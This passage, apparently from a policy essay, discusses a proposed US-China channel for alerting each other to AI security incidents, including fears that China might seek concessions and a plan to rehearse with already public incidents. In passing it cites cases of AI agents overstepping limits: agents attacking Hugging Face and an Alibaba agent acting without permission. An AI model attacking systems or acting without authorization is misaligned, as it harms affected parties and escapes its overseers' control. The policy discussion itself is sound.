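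Elmgren and Koh raise a different worry, that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally threatened. China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, is a sign of this. If Beijing came to see the channel mainly as a favor to Washington, it could again use silence to show displeasure.

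Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing," which could include discussions of incidents that are already public. The two governments could use these incidents to rehearse. American officials would fill in the alert they should have sent when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Chinese officials would say what else they had needed to know. Chinese officials would then fill in an alert for the Alibaba agent that acted without permission. Neither side would have to reveal a new incident, and both would find out whether their officials could complete the form in an hour.
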